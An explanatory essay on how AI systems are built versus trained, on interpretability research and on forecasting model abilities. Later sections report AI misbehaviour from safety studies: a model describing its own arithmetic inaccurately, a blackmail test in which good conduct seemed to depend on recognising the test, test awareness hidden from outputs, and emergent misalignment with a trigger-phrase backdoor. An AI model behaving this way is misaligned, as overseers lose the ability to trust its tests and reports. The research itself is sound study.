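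According to *CYC*, Lenat's account, the project had taken 100 person-years of work by the mid-1990s. The team had written about a million such statements, and the software had inferred millions more. In *Cyc*, an essay presented as an obituary for the project, Liu puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is less than $7 per rule and about 60 rules per person per working day. Liu nevertheless finds "no evidence of its general intelligence".

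Even Lenat did not plan to build everything by hand. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Liu's account of Lenat's prediction that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading and to run its own scientific experiments. The handwritten rules were supposed to bring Cyc to that point but never did.

The amount of knowledge was probably part of the problem. If each rule were 20 tokens long, the 30 million rules would come to 600 million tokens. Llama was trained on 26,000 times as much. A formal rule may be more useful than an ordinary sentence, but the difference in quantity is enormous.

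Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, is kinder than Liu and calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment". Its result is strong evidence against trying to reach general intelligence by writing down common sense one statement at a time. It is weaker evidence against design in general, because Cyc was a single project and, in Liu's view, a secretive and insular one. Cyc was also cheap by current standards. Bender cites a figure of $252.3 billion for worldwide AI investment in 2024, more than a thousand times what Cyc cost in 40 years. But much of that money presumably went to trained systems because they had begun to work.

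### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, thinks projects like Cyc fail for a general reason. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he bases this conclusion on four observations about the history of AI.

1. *Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.* This is hard to dispute. Chess programmers tried to include their understanding of the game, and speech researchers used what they knew about words and the human vocal tract. Cyc is a purer case than any of Sutton's examples.

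2. *This always helps in the short term and is satisfying for the researcher.* "Always" is probably too strong, but the reasoning is good. If computing power stays the same, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program.

3. *In the long run, progress stops, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.* Suppose handwritten knowledge is worth as much to a program as eight times the computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, a simpler program can catch up in six years at no extra cost. Sutton adds that the knowledge tends to complicate a program, making it harder to benefit from faster computers. Whether it really delayed progress is less certain, since nobody knows what the researchers would otherwise have done.

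4. *The breakthrough eventually comes from using more computation for search and learning.* Search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search combined with learning did the same for Go about 20 years later. Statistical methods overtook handcrafted ones in speech recognition, and neural networks overtook them in vision. The vision networks still have some knowledge built in, however, including convolution, which applies the same detector to every part of an image.

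The history supports Sutton's main conclusion, but it doesn't show that grown systems always beat built ones. Deep Blue, which won the 1997 chess match, was built: it relied mainly on search that people had programmed, and learning played little part. The less successful approach to computer chess relied on detailed human knowledge of the game. A handwritten general method that used enormous computing power well would fit all four observations, though nobody has found one that produces general intelligence. Sutton's examples are also all narrow tasks, and his argument depends on computing continuing to get cheaper.

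Language models are not a perfect example of the lesson either. Karpathy reports that Sutton himself doubts they fit it, because they depend on a limited supply of human text and may pick up human biases. Karpathy thinks the criticism has some merit, but regards the lesson as an ideal that real systems may only approach. Like Lenat's team, the developers of language models supply human knowledge, but they supply it as text instead of rules, and training extracts what is useful.

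### Hybrids and the harness

A system can be partly grown and partly built. The successful Go programs combined a search method designed by people with a learned ability to judge positions. Current proposals to combine trained networks with explicit rules or logic are often called neurosymbolic AI.

A trained model can suggest answers and a handwritten program can check them. Mathematicians can do this with proofs. A sound proof checker rejects every faulty proof, no matter how the model produced it, so nobody has to understand the model to trust the result. This only works when someone can state exactly what a correct answer is, which nobody can do for an essay or a business plan.

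Another approach uses a network to turn images or sentences into symbols, then applies handwritten rules to the symbols. People can read and correct these rules, but somebody has to write them, and doing that for everyday life runs into the same problem Cyc had. A model that works out its own symbolic rules, as Astra did in the ARC games, avoids that work, but then nobody has specified the rules in advance.

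Every deployed model is also part of a simpler hybrid, because it runs inside a harness. Programmers can read and change any line of the harness's code. If the harness provides no way to send email, the system can't send email, whatever the model outputs. "Grown" therefore describes the model better than it describes the whole product.

The harness can greatly affect results, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, but most of the ability comes from the model. An untrained network in the same harness would produce gibberish.

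### Why generality has to be tested

Some built systems have a specification that lets people know what they can do without relying on tests. For example, a program that sorts a list has to return the same items in the right order, and a programmer can prove from the code that it will do so for every possible list.

In theory, even general intelligence can be established from a system's definition, without testing. For example, it follows from AIXI's definition that it gets the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

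Nobody can currently show from a language model's design that it is general, so people have to test it on tasks. Its developers specified a loss and an architecture, and neither implies that the model will be able to write a legal brief or learn an unfamiliar game. A definition of AGI that required a particular component, such as a module for general learning, would also be hard to apply, because the developers didn't build separate modules for different abilities into the network.

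Building a system by hand would not necessarily remove the need for tests. Anyone with access to Cyc could read its rules, but they couldn't tell from the rules whether the whole system could cope with a new situation. A specification also can't list every task a general system should handle, because the system should also handle tasks nobody thought of. A designed system would avoid the need for tests only if its design explained why it could handle such tasks, as AIXI's does.

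Test results support a narrower conclusion than a proof would. If a system succeeds at all of 300 tasks drawn at random from a collection, its failure rate on that collection is probably below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. The result does not show how the system would do on kinds of tasks the collection left out, which are often the ones that matter most for a claim of general intelligence.

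Testers also have to decide what passing a test shows about a model. Trott says it will take a good deal of philosophical and experimental work to establish whether tests of grammar or of understanding other minds measure those abilities in a language model. Bender makes a similar complaint about benchmarks and wants AI systems to undergo severe tests before anyone uses them.

Testers can also miss an ability. A tester who never asks a model to translate Portuguese will not discover that it can, and nobody has a complete list of things to ask. If researchers could work out from the weights how a model handles unfamiliar problems, they could reason about its generality as they would from a design, rather than relying on tests alone.

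## What is known about the inside of a trained model

Anyone who downloads Llama can see all of its weights and use them to recalculate any answer it gives. But recalculating the answer "Austin" to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas doesn't show whether the model first worked out that the state was Texas. Researchers can now identify intermediate steps like this for some prompts, and their methods improved quickly in 2026. They still disagree about how much of a model anyone understands, partly because they mean different things by "understand".

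### What the numbers leave out

Unlike the weights, a model's activations change with each input. They include the list of numbers that each layer of Llama updates for a token. Across all layers, these lists contain more than two million numbers per token. Anyone running the model can inspect all of its activations. Engineers also know the training rule and every step of the arithmetic.

Trott describes a gap between levels of analysis. At a high level, people can say that attention brings in information from earlier tokens. At a low level, they can calculate exactly what one part of the attention step does with one input. Without further research, though, they don't know which of the model's behaviors that part helps to produce. They have learned this for a few parts, such as the "induction circuit" found in several models. It detects an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts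 that the same token will follow it again. If a story has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, the circuit makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada".

Yudkowsky and Soares use a car to make a similar point in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on their book's website. A car's differential lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds in a bend. Someone who explained it in terms of quantum fields could be right about every atom without explaining what the gears do.

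### How researchers find concepts

Single neurons, the units inside a layer, were hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was "superposition", in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Researchers therefore began to look for concepts in directions, which are particular combinations of activations.

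Suppose a model had only two activations, and "Texas" was the direction (0.6, 0.8) while "California" was (0.8, −0.6). If the activations are (3, 4), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for Texas and 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 for California. Texas is strongly present, although neither activation represents it alone. A researcher can replace Texas with California by subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and adding 5 × (0.8, −0.6), which gives (4, −3). If the model then answers as though the question were about California, the directions affect the answer and aren't just correlated with it.

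Real models have thousands of activations at each layer and represent even more concepts, so the directions that represent them overlap. Researchers often find these directions by training a second network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. They then look at the texts that activate each feature and label it.

### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

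In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to connect features into whole procedures. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, by building a replacement model that used 30 million features in place of the original's neurons, with corrections added wherever the two disagreed. For each prompt, they drew an "attribution graph" showing which features contributed to which others and to the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude, so they tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

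For the question about Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut also led more directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, and looked up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the right answer. But when someone asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating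 explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. So asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to find out.

The same lookup feature was active in texts that contain no obvious sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and Claude used the feature to predict that year. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This is better evidence of a general ability than another correct sum would be, because Claude used the same piece of arithmetic for very different tasks.

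Claude also planned rhymes, even though it produces one token at a time. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" there changed the wording that led up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a planned word of their own in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed it.

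The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. The published examples are all successes, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happened inside the model. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, reports that the graphs worked on several other models but again explained only a minority of prompts.

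Some of the interventions were also unnaturally strong. To make Claude give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. The experiment shows that those features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do.

### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a simpler method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It looks for the words that a model is ready to use at some point, whether or not it is about to use them. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives a formula that can be written as:

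word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at an intermediate layer. J is a table of rates of change, estimating how a small change in h would alter the activations at the final layer, for that token and later ones. The researchers average J over 1,000 prompts so that it reflects what the activations usually lead the model to say, not just their effect in one text. "Norm" rescales the result, and W, the model's own last step, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens form a readable list.

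Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They also replaced "France" with "China" in the same way when asking about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so the separate procedures behind them must have used the same internal representation of the country.

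Anthropic calls the patterns that the lens detects the J-space. They account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Deleting them left Claude fluent and about as good at multiple-choice questions as before, but reduced its performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero. The lens therefore shows a small but important part of the model's activity. It works badly in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that a newer version detects intermediate steps more reliably.

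The lens has changed how researchers interpret a safety test. In one invented scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When Anthropic switched off the patterns connected with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behavior may have depended partly on recognizing the test, which nobody could have learned from its answers.

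Another new method describes a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write the description and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

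They used the technique to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to a 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, it helped trace unexpected answers in Russian to badly formatted training data. It also revealed signs that the model believed it was being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 safety tests. On seven of those 10, its output never mentioned this. The rate in ordinary use was 4%, so a result just above 5% would mean little by itself.

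### Are single neurons readable after all?

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons too early. He helped produce some of the best-known evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. In his view, when a neuron seems to have unrelated jobs, one has usually grown out of another. A neuron that detected the letters "iy", for example, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activity separately), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined.

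Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. He and his colleagues at the startup Goodfire have since published a more formal companion paper. Reaction has been divided, and The Information titled its article *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. But researchers at Anthropic have reached a similar conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a small version of Llama is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1%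 of the time or less.

Even a label for every neuron would leave much unexplained about how neurons together produce a model's behavior. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that neurons were generally worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples, though they steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods.

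Developers might also design networks that are easier to interpret. Cammarata did this with InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He changed some of the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced such changes to help deep networks learn, and interpretability was a side effect, so it doesn't seem to have reduced performance in this case. The result may not hold for leading language models, which are far larger and do much more.

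However, replacing part of an existing model with a readable approximation can make the model much worse at predicting text, evidently because the approximation leaves out something important. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting the best approximation then available at one layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

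### Complete understanding as a goal

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its text may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what led to these actions.

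Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case in which adding a direction to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Lindsey bases his argument more on urgency than on disappointment. Neither change shows that complete understanding is impossible, and Cammarata's results, if they hold up, make it look more feasible than it did when Nanda's team changed its approach.

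### What people mean by "understand"

| What "understanding a model" requires | Who uses a standard like this | Leading language models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing every calculation | People who call models "just math" | Met by anyone who has the weights |
| Identifying many of the concepts in use, and what changing them does | Nanda | Partly met |
| Explaining a particular decision | Lenders who must justify refusing a mortgage | Met for some simple prompts |
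| Knowing the whole meaning of every number | Yudkowsky and Soares | Not met |

A model does consist of math, but If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares calling it "just math" to calling humans "just biochemistry". The arithmetic doesn't explain why Claude chose the word "rabbit", just as biochemistry doesn't explain why someone changed jobs.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American and British governments that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI reasoning. Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had also made the claim to the US Senate, later acknowledged that it wasn't true.

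Yudkowsky and Soares judge interpretability against Deep Blue, whose engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. By that standard, they think interpretability has achieved less than one-thousandth of what is needed, though they say they didn't calculate the figure. Amodei, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, guessed that people understand perhaps 3% of how neural networks work. These estimates are hard to compare because nobody has defined a unit of understanding.

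Yudkowsky and Soares made their estimate before the 2026 work on neurons, which might persuade them to raise it. But a neuron with one main function and a few related ones is still not a number with a single meaning.

The research lab Transluce investigated why a small Llama model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active neurons had to do with the September 11 attacks, other dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity connected with dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that the same correction would have been trivial in a five-line program written by a person.

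Partial understanding is useful, since it was enough to fix that mistake. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argued that years of this research had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. That was already too harsh, given the results on addition and rhyme, and later investigations of Claude make it harder to defend. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda thinks that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if they combine it with other methods.

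At that rate, a researcher would notice a particular concept about 81% of the time if the gaps were random, but they may not be. If a method can't represent a concept at all, repeating the measurement won't reveal it. Researchers with a partial understanding of a model can therefore show that it is using a concept much more reliably than they can show that it isn't. That may be enough to find the cause of a known error, but not to rule out a hidden plan.

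Amodei's more ordinary example of why opacity matters is mortgage lending. Where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, they may be unable to use a model whose reasoning nobody can see. A lender needs the real reason for each refusal, though not the meaning of every weight. Asking the model isn't enough, because its explanation might be plausible but wrong, as Claude's was when it described how it added 36 and 59.

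## How far a trained system can be predicted

People can sometimes predict what a system will do without understanding it. For example, a bank may be able to forecast how many mortgage applications a model will refuse next month without knowing why it refused a particular one. This weakens the common argument that AI systems are unpredictable because they are grown. Developers can forecast a model's loss well while their methods stay the same, and its average test scores fairly well over short periods. They are much worse at forecasting when a particular ability will appear, and worse still at forecasting how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested.

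### From "grown" to "unpredictable"

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody writes a model's weights or lists its abilities in advance.
2. Nobody can yet work out from the weights everything the model will do.
3. People can predict a system only if they can derive its behavior from its design or its inner workings.
4. So nobody can predict what a trained model will do.

The first two steps are broadly true of today's leading models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), accepts something close to them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler and "less interpretable process", rather than design it from scratch.

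Step 3 is false as it stands. A life insurer can forecast fairly accurately how many of its 100,000 customers will die in a year, even though it can't derive a customer's date of death from biology. The forecast relies on records of similar people, so it fails if something new, such as an epidemic, changes the pattern.

A more defensible version of step 3 is that people who can't derive a system's behavior have to extrapolate from cases they have observed. Their predictions are reliable only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones. How much this limits them depends on what they want to predict.

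### Scaling laws

Loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, is the easiest target. A scaling law relates it to the amount of computing used in training:

loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what name a novelist will give a new character. Researchers find a and b by training a series of smaller models and fitting a curve to their losses.

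With b = 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89.

| Compute | Part of the loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| Starting amount | 0.30 |
| 10 times as much | 0.27 |
| 100 times | 0.24 |
| 1,000 times | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.15 |

Halving this part of the loss takes about a million times the compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found a relationship of this kind, with an exponent close to 0.05, that held over many orders of magnitude. Their formula left out the floor.

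OpenAI used such a law to forecast GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that engineers fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and that the prediction was accurate. They didn't need to understand any of GPT-4's weights to make it.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 because he wants AI companies to use loss when they agree on safety limits. OpenAI measured these losses on company code that it had kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the published figure is the average loss per token. The "perplexity" in Pachocki's title is the number e raised to the power of this average.

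GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a perplexity of 2.1, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released.

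The loss fell unevenly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. The loss then began to fall quickly. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data for released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it fell by almost 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with less than 0.02 at the old rate.

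The figure of seven is approximate. METR's estimates range from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). OpenAI concedes that its set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

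The way models divide text into tokens may distort the chart. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the page into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other uses longer tokens and needs only 90, its loss per token is 1.00. OpenAI changed its token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't correct for the change, the chart could hide some real progress in 2024 and make the later speed-up look larger. That would not explain the steep drop in 2026, however, unless the vocabulary changed again.

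*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published two weeks later, gives Anthropic's losses, which also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. They come from different code, so the numbers themselves aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

### Why a smooth law can mislead

A scaling law relates loss to compute, but OpenAI's chart shows loss by date, so the speed-up doesn't refute scaling laws. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis, which would show whether OpenAI used more compute or used it more efficiently.

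Both probably happened. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. AI systems may instead have begun to speed up the research themselves, but gw reasonably treats the ordinary explanation as the default. If that explanation is right, an insider could have predicted the drop, though not by extending the line on the chart.

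A scaling law holds for one way of training models, and developers keep changing their methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 months, so a year of better methods could have improved performance as much as using 1.5 times the compute, or as much as using 64 times.

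In small experiments, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the best public training texts and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. A curve fitted to models trained on the 2019 text would therefore be a poor guide to models trained on the 2025 text, even if both curves were smooth.

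Small experiments can also give the wrong answer about a new method. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design might be 1.1 times as efficient as the usual one in a small training run but 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times the compute. A developer who had tested it only on small models would expect it to save about 9% of the compute in the large run, but it would save 75%.

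Using loss as a legal or voluntary limit could make it unreliable as a predictor of ability. Kaplan argues that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. The relationship between loss and ability would then change even if nobody intended to cheat.

### Average scores

Customers pay for models that can do things, so it is more useful to forecast test scores. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen fairly regularly in the short term. On Epoch AI's list, the top score for an OpenAI model rose from 147.1 in April 2025 (o3) to 155.1 in December (GPT-5.2 Pro), or about one point a month. Extending that line to March 2026 gives 157.9, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6.

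This is only one easy case, and the same method would have failed badly in 2024. As nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun that year, the index started rising about twice as fast when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length. A forecast made just before the change would have predicted about half the gain that followed. Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025. The trend was roughly straight before and after each break, but nothing in the earlier part of the line indicated that a break was coming.

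Loss did not predict the gains either, because developers measure it before the later stage of training that produced them. Kaplan's comparison uses Anthropic's version of the index, so its scores differ slightly from Epoch's.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
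| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to successful answers. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower, so a limit based only on loss could block GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

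In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite way. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching break in Epoch's index or its own. Techkoll reports a hypothesis from three METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning. A model that improves at this can gain on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have relied on different mixtures of the two kinds of progress at different times, which would explain why neither measure can replace the other.

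Predictions also depend on the choice of tests. Epoch AI used four measures to look for faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models, and found it in three. The exception was a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training hasn't focused on that kind of work, which may be why progress there continued on its earlier trend. An average score therefore best predicts performance on tasks like the ones it includes.

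### Sudden abilities

An average can rise steadily while individual abilities appear at very different times. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but the version with 13 billion weights did much better. Someone extrapolating from the smaller versions would have predicted continued failure.

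*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in reply that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer requires ten correct steps, and the model has the same, independent chance of getting each one right. The chance of a fully correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
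|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement at the steps of a problem looks sudden when only fully correct answers earn credit. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, GPT-3's measured progress became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence in one large collection of benchmarks occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

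This explanation of many sharp curves is convincing, but the jumps still matter. A tax return with one wrong step out of ten is still wrong, so a rise in the success rate from 11% to 60% is a real improvement for the person who needs the return.

The example also shows that a sudden jump in ability can be predictable. A researcher who knew that a task had ten steps, and measured the accuracy per step in small models, could forecast the jump. But nobody knows how many steps most abilities involve, or whether they depend on steps at all.

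Partial credit hasn't solved the forecasting problem. Schaeffer, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) studied why multiple-choice scores remained hard to predict. A major reason is that the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If the three wrong options get 20% each, it picks the right answer. If one wrong option gets 45%, it picks that one instead. A forecaster would have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes as models grow, which is much harder than predicting the probability of the right one.

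Other results suggest that scoring alone does not explain some jumps in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that models performed at the level of guessing on certain tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and improved after that. The pattern remained under scoring rules that give partial credit. A developer can use such a threshold to make forecasts, but only after some model has crossed it.

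OpenAI's chart has the same limitation. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. No one could have inferred that from the loss alone. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could have predicted a planned model's loss from its scaling laws without knowing what the model would be able to do. Extrapolating from early scores on ARC-AGI-3 would also have missed the rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months.

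Developers have had some success predicting single abilities. The GPT-4 report also describes an accurate forecast of how many problems GPT-4 would solve on a subset of a programming benchmark, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But the same report mentions that models had become worse as they grew at judging whether a bet had been a good decision without being misled by its outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well, so a forecast based on the earlier models would have been wrong even about the direction of change.

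Kinniment and colleagues say that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. This is a more basic difficulty, because a forecast of an ability is of limited use if nobody can tell afterward whether it came true.

### Conduct

A model's abilities are different from its tendencies. A model that can write insecure code might do so only when asked, or it might add such code to a customer's program unprompted. Averages are of limited use in assessing how a model behaves, because a rare action can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones.

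In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. None of the training examples expressed any view about people or AI.

They then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They classed about 20% of its answers to eight questions they had selected as misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to about 50%.

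In one control, a model trained on secure code showed no such effect, so the cause wasn't extra training on programming in general. In another, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. That model hardly ever gave misaligned answers, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the change. The change seems to have depended also on what the flawed answers implied about the assistant's intentions toward the user.

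The researchers also trained a version on examples that contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. This version almost never misbehaved without the phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would have concluded that the model was fine.

The result surprised the people who found it, and checking the training examples one by one would not have suggested it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) later reported that an internal pattern associated with villainous characters in text became more active in models with this problem. The first case was unpredictable in practice, but a similar one is now much easier to predict because developers can look for it.

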